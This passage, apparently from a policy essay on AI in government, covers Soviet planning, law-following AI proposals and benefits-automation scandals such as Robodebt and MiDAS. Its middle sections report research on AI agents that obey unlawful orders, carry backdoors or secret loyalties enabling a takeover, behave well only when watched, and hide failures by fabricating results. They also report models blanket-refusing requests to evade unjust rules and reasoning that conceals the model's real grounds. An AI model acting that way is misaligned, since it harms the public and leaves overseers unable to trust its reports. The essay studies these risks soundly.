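In the end, the state's own forces and officials let the protests succeed. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Some militiamen had not turned up for duty, and local leaders, who had no clear orders from Berlin, held their forces back. A month later, a confused television announcement drew a growing crowd to a crossing in the Berlin Wall where Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer for 25 years, was in charge. He repeatedly phoned his superiors for instructions, got no usable answer,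 and opened the gate.

Jäger was a loyal officer who had to decide for himself because his orders did not fit the situation. An automated gate with the same orders would probably have stayed shut. But an AI agent would not have panicked and fired into the crowd, which was a real danger that night because the guards were frightened and armed.

### What Soviet planners could not find out

Harari sees dictatorships as networks that send all information to one centre. He says the people at the Soviet centre could not process so much information fast enough and had no way to correct their mistakes, so the economy kept getting worse. An AI system, by contrast, gets better with more data. According to one hypothesis he describes, AI could therefore make central control work in this century. He objects that such a system would still make terrible mistakes, and nobody would be in a position to correct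 it.

Faster processing would have solved only part of the Soviet problem, because much of the information was false. A factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year, so managers hid what their factories could produce. The economist Joseph Berliner documented this in the 1950s by interviewing managers who had left the country. In Soviet Uzbekistan, officials spent years reporting cotton that nobody had harvested. Governments can now check a cotton harvest with cameras and satellites, but it is much harder for them to check a manager's estimate of what his factory could do under a better plan.

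Some knowledge never gets into reports. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on what people know about their particular time and place. A foreman, for example, may know which machine is about to fail without ever having written it down. AI systems with sensors could collect more of this knowledge than any Soviet ministry could, though people would still have reasons to keep some of it to themselves.

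Sometimes accurate information did reach the central government. The 1937 Soviet census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin's earlier claims implied, partly because of the famine his policies had caused. Stalin suppressed the results and had leading statisticians arrested, some of whom were shot. AI cannot stop a ruler from rejecting accurate information, because a ruler who punishes statisticians for bad news can also order a model's developers to change its output.

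Soviet officials also obstructed automation. From the 1960s, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted a national computer network to manage the economy. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes how rival ministries fought over control of the network, and the leadership never funded the full plan. Staff who benefit from a poorly informed ruler will probably resist AI in the same way, at least while the ruler still needs them.

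### Whether AI agents would refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace officials, developers could train them to refuse orders that an honest official should refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making this a condition of government use. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law whenever it helps the person they serve. Soldiers ordered to assassinate a president's rival have a legal duty to refuse and may go to prison if they obey, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI henchman. It could also pick political opponents for tax audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so.

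O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund AI agents for surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons only if the government first proves in tests that the agents obey core laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that this would prevent violations rather than punish them afterwards. That matters because courts often cannot hold officials liable. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that an agent might behave well only while someone is watching, or have a backdoor that switches off its restraint when a user enters a secret phrase.

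The evidence so far is mixed, but in the most direct comparison with people, AI agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from experiments in which participants delegated tasks that allowed cheating. Explicit prohibitions reduced the AI agents' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and cheating in an experiment is much less serious than persecuting someone.

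Another result from the same research may matter more for governments. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that over 80% of people cheated when they could give the machine a general goal, and that fewer did when they had to specify rules. A minister might tell an AI agent to "reduce disruption before the election" without ordering anything illegal. A human official given the same instruction would have to decide what it meant and might ask for it in writing.

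Models are more likely to refuse an order when it is plainly criminal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites a test in which most models refused more than 90% of requests to violate the laws of war. It calls their ability to refuse fragile, because the test requests were overt and real ones may be disguised. A model may also refuse and then help anyway. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, ChatGPT said it could not help suppress dissidents, then described how a government system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify organisers.

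*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 AI models respond to requests for help with gaining power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. When the request was to take power, they refused 13.8% of the time if one person would lose it and 41.3% if a whole society would. This increase is encouraging, but the models still gave at least some help in more than half of the cases where a society would lose power. They also refused 20.3% of comparison requests that shifted no power. The requests asked for advice and named no illegal method, so they were far milder than an order to jail an opponent. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

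A government that deploys a model can also write its system prompt. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. Without such a prompt, the models expressed these views much less often in realistic tasks than in questionnaires. The prompt's effect suggests that a commercial chatbot's default behaviour is a poor guide to what the same model would do in a ministry, although expressing a view is different from carrying out an order.

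### Obedience to unjust law

Training a model to respect rules can also make it favor whoever wrote them. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) invented 1,290 cases in which someone, such as a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, asks for help getting around a rule. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or had justified exceptions. Models refused 75.4% of requests to evade these rules, and 59.6% of the requests that required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience.

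The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules. They helped people evade the rule in 24.6% of cases where it was indefensible and 4.2% where it was just. They helped in 32.9% of cases where the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. But more permissive models were not always better at telling good rules from bad ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of requests to evade good ones. All these requests came from people subject to a rule, so the results don't show whether a model would help an official enforce it.

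The same difficulty affects the proposal for law-following AI. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on the idea, objected that such a system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis because the law required it. Lentz's work on the Dutch registers also served decrees that the occupiers called law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would require agents to obey constitutional law as well, which helps when a president defies the constitution but not when a dictator has rewritten it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that a system could follow the letter of the law and still violate its purpose, and suggests training systems in accepted methods of legal reasoning.

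A model with a conscience would be more like the policemen who leaked the Paris arrests, but it would also raise the question of who chose its values. If it refused an elected government's lawful orders because it judged them wrong, millions of copies with the same trained disposition might refuse at once, which could stop a policy across the whole country. Prussian officials could thwart a decree too, but they did so gradually and in different ways.

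None of these tests placed an AI agent in a government office where a superior ordered it to break the law. Researchers could run such a test with fictional case files and compare the agent with experienced officials. They would need to include vague goals as well as explicit orders, and repeat the test after the government changed the system prompt or retrained the model.

### New dependence on those who run the systems

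A state that replaces its staff with AI still depends on the people who supply the chips, update the models and keep the computers running. A few hundred engineers could have more leverage than thousands of clerks, since one of them might stop the whole system. The Iranian oil workers had this kind of power. But a ruler can pay a few hundred people very well and watch them closely, and would need fewer of them if AI systems maintained each other.

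Those engineers may also use their leverage for themselves. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A supplier or an engineer who built such loyalties into a state's AI agents could take over an administration that still appeared to obey its ruler. This would limit the ruler's power without benefiting the public.

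Harari thinks dictators should be afraid of AI because it could become a more powerful subordinate than the people it replaced. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A dictator who replaced his generals with obedient AI systems would remove the most common threat to his rule, but Harari argues that the AI could easily learn to manipulate a paranoid ruler.

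An AI system could mislead a ruler even if it had no aims of its own and nobody was using it to manipulate him. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents based on 11 language models tasks with obstacles, such as missing information sources. The agents typically hid their failures by guessing results, substituting other sources or making up files, and telling them not to helped only a little. These were ordinary tasks, and newer agents may do better. But a planner who received such reports would be misinformed much as Moscow was about Uzbek cotton.

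A ruler could have a second AI system check the first, though the two might share the same errors. He could also send human inspectors to look at the fields, and they would find more if they were allowed to contradict the official figures. Stalin's statisticians had contradicted official figures, so a ruler who wanted accurate reports would have to give people some of the protection he had hoped not to give them.

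## Notice, reasons and appeal

People affected by an official decision are often the first to know that the figures behind it are wrong. An appeal lets them report the error, even if the reviewer missed it and no official wanted to look for it. The value of an appeal depends on contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, get reasons for it, challenge it and have it reversed.

To contest a refusal, the cleaner whose employer pays her every four weeks has to know that there was a decision, which she would not if an automated phone line had talked her out of applying. She also needs a reason she can answer, such as "we counted £2,400 for March, from payments on 1 and 29 March", instead of just "your income is above the limit". Someone with the power to change the result then has to hear her case. If the office is stopping a benefit she already receives, she needs the money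 to continue until the appeal is decided, because she still has to pay rent while she waits.

A slow appeal can do more harm than the mistake it corrects. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 opinion piece, describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

### Robodebt in Australia

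Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records yearly income. Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student works full-time from July to December, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. In January she goes back to her studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit. To keep the sums simple, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

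| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,300 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,200 |

A woman who reported her income honestly and received the right amount still gets a bill for $5,200. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. That assumption rarely fits people without full-time jobs, and it fits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

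Robodebt's software correctly divided people's annual income into fortnightly averages, but social security law required the government to use what they had actually earned in each fortnight. Officials chose to send the bills anyway. Staff had previously treated a mismatch between reported income and tax data as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

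Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before Robodebt started, that income averaging did not fit the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

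Some people won their appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. The government did not appeal these decisions to a higher court, which might have ruled against the method as a whole. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them.

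Victoria Legal Aid took one recipient's case to the Federal Court. In November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' advice, the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income and conceded that her debt was invalid.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The number of victims depends on who is included, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more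 than 500,000.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and referred several officials for civil or criminal proceedings, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Among its 57 recommendations, the commission said the benefits agency should stop collecting disputed debts unless a law expressly allowed it. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that senior officials be told about them.

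### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles it after the year ends. Parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the administration held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share had no right to any allowance. Suppose a year's childcare costs €11,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and a mother can document only €900 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule she would repay about €91, but the administration would demand the full €10,000.

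Software played a smaller part here than in Australia. From 2013 the administration used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the model only chose which applications to check. Officials decided to stop payments to hundreds of parents at once because those parents used a childminding agency under suspicion. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

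The parents could appeal, but for a long time this did them little good because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. On appeal, judges can correct an official who misapplies a rule, but these officials were applying the rule as the judges understood it.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, had contested the stopped payments since 2014. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax administration wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors disregarded the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept pressing for documents, and in October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its interpretation.

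A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month, having promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The early estimate was some 26,000 affected parents, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. Compensation has cost billions of euros, and many families waited years for their cases to close.

### MiDAS in Michigan

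In Michigan, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) recorded findings of fraud against unemployed people without requiring an official to look at the case. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the records differed. If the claimant failed to reply within ten days or chose certain answers, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud. State law set a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

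Many people never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. Some first learned of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, poor notices kept people from appealing in time. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings they challenged were upheld.

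MiDAS ran without human checks from October 2013 to August 2015. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and a local television station aired a series of reports about innocent people owing tens of thousands of dollars. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the results, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

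Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains that the best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a review of only some of the 53,633 fraud cases, mainly those that the software had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 further cases, in which staff had generally played some part. The agency reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Staff involvement was therefore associated with a lower rate of false accusations, but the rate was still high.

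Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged. The state refunded about $21 million by 2017 and agreed to reforms. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Stopping the automatic accusations took less than two years, but compensation took nine.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until January 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm that used about 60 answers from an assessment to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The state also argued that nurses' decisions could be arbitrary.

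Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, 2020). Overall, 47% of participants lost hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016). People complained within weeks, but the nurses could only tell them that the computer had decided.

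During a federal trial that autumn, the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, worked through the assessment of Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old, and found that the state's software had put her in the wrong category. The Markup (2020) reports that the supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this error reduced the care hours of hundreds of people.

These bugs explain only some of the cuts. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had harmed about 19% of recipients, fewer than the 47% who lost hours. State officials had decided how much care each category would receive, and had ignored Fries's advice to introduce the change gradually and let people make some adjustments to the results.

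The federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. The state rewrote its notices and resumed the cuts. In a separate case, a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone in May 2018, because the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting it, Associated Press (2018) reported. By then the algorithm had been in use for 28 months. Neither judge found that the algorithm gave people too little care.

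*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the legal aid lawyer who led the cases, slightly overstates the outcome when it says that a court threw the algorithm out. The department held public hearings, adopted a proper rule and won permission to use the algorithm again in October 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. It switched to another method in January 2019.

The ban also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal agency refused to let Arkansas go back to relying on nurses' judgement. When the ban ended, almost 2,400 people were waiting for the state to process their applications.

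The lawyer says in a second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the replacement classified 30% of participants as ineligible for any care. According to state figures in Arkansas Business, the share was 17% for existing recipients and 33% for new applicants. The state later accepted that nearly 150 people it had refused were eligible.

Three people who appealed immediately and asked to keep their care still lost it for months. They sued, and Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023) reports that each received $120,000. The state also agreed to continue benefits automatically for anyone who appeals on time. Most people who lost care had no such remedy, because states are generally immune from lawsuits for benefits people have already missed.

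### Who found the errors

People in all four places knew quickly that something was wrong with their own case, but finding the rule or code behind thousands of wrong decisions took far longer. An appeal officer normally looks at a single file and has no duty to ask who else has the same problem. In Arkansas, officials who discovered the cerebral palsy error discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge it.

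The people who made that connection mostly worked outside the agencies, as legal aid lawyers, journalists or ombudsmen. Some insiders had seen the problem early, but their advice did not leave the agencies. Relying on outsiders is fragile, because a legal aid office with fewer lawyers would not have done Fries's calculation. The Australian commission asked the government to consider this kind of work when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

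We can't infer from four scandals how often automated decisions fail, because only failures lead to inquiries, or how many failures remain undiscovered. Bunnell suspects in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* that many do, partly because suppliers can hide their code as a trade secret. Two of his examples are as large as those above. Colorado's benefits software contained more than 900 mistakes that led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and a Michigan program wrongly removed more than 19,000 people from food assistance because it matched them with outstanding warrants.

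All of these systems were simple by today's standards, which made it easier for their victims to challenge them. Income averaging harmed hundreds of thousands of Australians in the same way, so they could compare letters, and one test case covered the method used against all of them. A language-model agent might misread one person's payslip and another's tenancy agreement. Both people would have a real grievance, but they would find it harder to prove a common fault, and a court might not let them sue together.

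### The right to a hearing in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give people notice, reasons and a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. At the hearing, they can present evidence and question witnesses against them. The court reasoned that someone who loses the means to live while waiting for a decision is in a desperate position. Brown and colleagues explain that the same protection applies when a state reduces a benefit.

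The protection has limits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. It told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to lead to a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help and cost the government. A new applicant also has a weaker claim to payments during a dispute than someone already receiving them.

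Courts disagree about what a notice must contain. In the Arkansas case the judge wanted reasons "as specific as reasonably practicable", with references to the assessment and the algorithm. Judges in Idaho and West Virginia required the states to explain which information led to a cut, but did not require the notice to mention the software.

A notice of that kind would have helped the cleaner, whose file contained a wrong figure, but not Ethel Jacobs. The answers in her assessment could all have been right, but the software made an error when it sorted them, and nobody could have found that error by reading her letter. For such errors, an affected person needs someone who can examine the rules, which is why the Australian commission wanted agencies to make the rules available to independent experts.

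The Idaho case concerned a spreadsheet that set care budgets for about 4,000 people with developmental disabilities. The state had collected 3,512 records to build it but used only 733, because the rest were incomplete or unreliable. It then refused to disclose the formula. In a ruling that went further than most, the judge found the results so unreliable that using them was unconstitutional, and ordered the state to make sure that everyone facing a cut had a suitable person to help with the appeal. Without such help, someone who cannot understand the letter about the cut can make little use of a right to a hearing.

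No general federal law gives Americans a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Colorado had passed a law giving people rights to notice, explanation and human review in certain sectors. The Contrarian reports that the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law in April 2026, and that the state greatly weakened it within weeks, before any court had ruled.

### Rights in the European Union and Britain

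Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Even then, people must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision.

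The word "solely" left a gap, because a company could produce a score automatically and say that someone else made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask how her score was calculated, since the lender did not know.

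The ruling matters to governments because they often divide decisions in the same way. If a ministry calculates a fraud score and a city nearly always refuses people with a high one, the score may count as the decision, even though a city official signs the letter. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that only selects someone for a check. A check that requires people to send in payslips is a nuisance for most of them, but it can leave others unable to pay their rent.

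A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice decided that she had a right to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. It did not have to hand over its algorithm, but giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough. It might be sufficient to explain how different data would have changed the result. The cleaner, for example, could be told, "If we had counted one payday in March instead of two, you would have qualified."

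Companies cannot refuse to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret. If they make that claim, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in disclosure. This is better than the position Bunnell describes in the United States, though the woman still needs the patience to bring a case.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 86 will let people ask the organisation that used such a system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 86 does not give people a right to a new decision, so anyone who wants to appeal will have to do so under another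 law.

Britain, by contrast, kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on solely automated decisions with general permission, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement, which should make it harder for organisations to avoid the rules by having someone merely sign off on the decision.

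Under the old British rules, an agency had to justify the automation before using it. The new rules rely more on individuals to object afterwards, although most do not object.

### How few people appeal

In Arkansas, 196 people had appealed at one point before the federal ruling. Nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who made procedural arguments. About 4,000 people eventually faced cuts, so even if only half of them had received cuts by then, fewer than one in ten had appealed.

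Better figures come from the private insurance plans that cover about half of Medicare patients. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and succeeded at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. The plans therefore reversed, at least partly, about 9.6% of all refusals.

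The figures don't show that most of the other refusals were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and doctors may add a missing document when they do. But they do mean that an agency cannot cite a small number of appeals as proof that its software works. MiDAS would have seemed to work by that measure while it was falsely accusing tens of thousands of people, because many of them never saw the accusation.

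Illness, shame, poor English and fear of losing more keep people from appealing. A 30-day deadline is short for someone in hospital, and Arkansas extended its deadline by only five days in the settlement.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

People who appeal a decision respond to the reason they were given, but a reason written by a language model may not be why the decision was made.

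Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint at an answer added. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why an office cannot assume that a fluent explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

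An AI agent in a benefits office might refuse a claim because of a caseworker's old note that the applicant "seems evasive", but write that her income is too high. She would then send payslips to correct the income figure, while the note that led to the refusal would stay in her file for the next decision.

The Austrian ruling requires an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so an invented reason should not satisfy it. The office could check the reason by running the case again with one fact changed. If removing the note turns a refusal into an approval, the note affected the decision, regardless of the reason given in the letter. Since an agent may give different answers to the same file, the office would have to run each version perhaps twenty times. Software could do this easily, but a claimant cannot do it without access to the system.

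### AI on both sides of an appeal

AI can also help people complain. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim examined more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and used a detection tool to estimate which ones people had written with a language model. The complaints it identified were more likely to obtain relief from the financial company. Detection tools make mistakes, and people who use AI may differ from those who don't, but the researchers also found in experiments that editing complaints with a language model made them more persuasive.

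AI tools could help legal aid offices too. In a 2024 trial, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid professionals access to AI tools, and about 90% of survey respondents said they had become more productive. These self-ratings are weak evidence of better results for clients. Still, lawyers who spend less time on routine letters could take more cases like the one in Arkansas.

Companies that sell AI-written appeals make stronger claims. Claimable, which helps American patients challenge insurers, has reported success in more than 80% of its cases. That is close to the 81.7% success rate for appeals to private Medicare plans. The patients and insurers differ, so the comparison is rough, but the software may improve each appeal's chances less than Claimable's figure suggests. Its main effect could be to get more people to appeal. If the share of refusals that are appealed rose from 12% to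 24% and the success rate stayed the same, twice as many refusals would be reversed.

Using a chatbot to appeal carries risks. Language models sometimes invent legal rulings, and courts have caught hundreds of litigants and lawyers citing cases that do not exist. A chatbot also can't discover a fault like the one in Jacobs's case from a letter. But it could help the cleaner a lot by using her payslips and the refusal to draft a short letter about the two paydays.

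Agencies will get more appeals if writing one takes five minutes, and they have reasons to answer them with AI. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts rulings, which human referees then review. Officials hoped to cut the time spent on a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes. Faster rulings help people who have no income while they wait.

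But the claimant came to the hearing to have someone look at her evidence afresh, and a referee with five minutes may look mainly at the draft. A mistake at this stage is unusually hard to undo. American courts that hear a further appeal generally accept the referee's findings of fact if some reasonable evidence supports them, so a wrong figure from a misread payslip in the draft could become the official record of her earnings.

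## Audits, public registers and prior approval

An office that relies on appeals learns only about the people who complain. To find out how many others it has wrongly refused, someone has to check undisputed decisions. This is the purpose of an audit, in which people who neither built nor run a system examine it against stated criteria. Governments have also tried to catch faulty systems earlier by making agencies list them in public registers, assess them in advance or get permission to use them.

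### How an audit finds wrongful refusals

Auditors first define what counts as an error. In a benefits office, they might count a refusal as wrong if the applicant was entitled to the money given their actual circumstances. If they checked only whether officials had followed the program's steps, they would approve the refusal of the cleaner who is paid every four weeks, because the official chose one of the two options on the program's menu.

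They then draw a random sample of refusals and work out the right decision in each case without seeing the software's. They need payslips or a phone call to the applicant to do this, because rerunning the same payroll data would repeat the same mistakes.

Suppose an office refuses 3,000 claims a year, 600 of them wrongly. Only 150 people appeal, and 100 of them win. Auditors check 300 refusals chosen at random. The table shows what they would find on average.

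| | Paid every four weeks | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Refusals in the random sample | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusals in the sample | 32 | 28 | 60 |

If the office judged by appeals, it would think about 3% of its refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 20%. It would also look for the fault in the wrong place, because four in five successful appeals come from people with ordinary paydays. In this example, people paid every four weeks rarely appeal, because the letter gives their income as the reason and the payroll record seems to confirm it. The sample would show that 80% of the refusals in this group are wrong, which should lead the auditors to the missing menu option.

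The audit helps these people only if someone has to act on the report. The office would need to add the option and reopen the other 360 refusals in the group. At two hours a file, the audit would take one official 600 hours, or about three and a half months at 40 hours a week.

A sample of this size would miss many rare faults. If a mistake affected only ten of the 3,000 people, the sample would have about a one in three chance of including none of them. It would also leave out anyone whom an automated phone line had dissuaded from applying. The auditors would have to sample approvals as well to compare how often eligible people in each group are refused.

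American states already do something similar for food stamps. They re-examine random samples of cases, including refusals, and the federal government uses the results to calculate each state's error rates. So the method is practical on a large scale, at least where a government wants to measure its errors.

### Green's proposal for approval in advance

Audits find wrongful refusals only after people have gone without money. Green found that policies requiring human oversight mostly lack evidence that the oversight works, and wants agencies to justify a system before they use it.

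Under Green's proposal, an agency would first ask whether using an algorithm for the task is acceptable at all. He cites campaigners who want to ban police facial recognition however accurate it becomes. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests and outsiders can examine its code and data, whether or not staff trust it.

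Adding up someone's wages requires little judgement, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Deciding whether a family's troubles justify an emergency payment requires a lot, and Green would leave that to officials if the algorithm was untrustworthy. In cases between these two, officials would also decide by default, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

The agency would then have to test people and software together. Green found no policy that required such tests before an agency adopted a tool. He suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used it, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

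Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's consent to use surveillance technology. The council decides after a published report and a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

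In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion, an approach Green wants to replace. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs better safeguards than a judge's discretion.

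Public approval does not make a system accurate, however. A council might approve a crude fraud model because voters resent people on benefits. Green's default also favours existing human decisions. Officials make many mistakes, and a slow approval process could delay software that would correct them.

Amsterdam came fairly close to his process when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias and consulted a council representing benefit recipients, which opposed its use. An early version had wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. After the developers corrected this, a live pilot in 2023 showed a new bias against Dutch nationals and women, and the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing cases. The city abandoned the model, which would probably have passed if it had been tested only in the laboratory.

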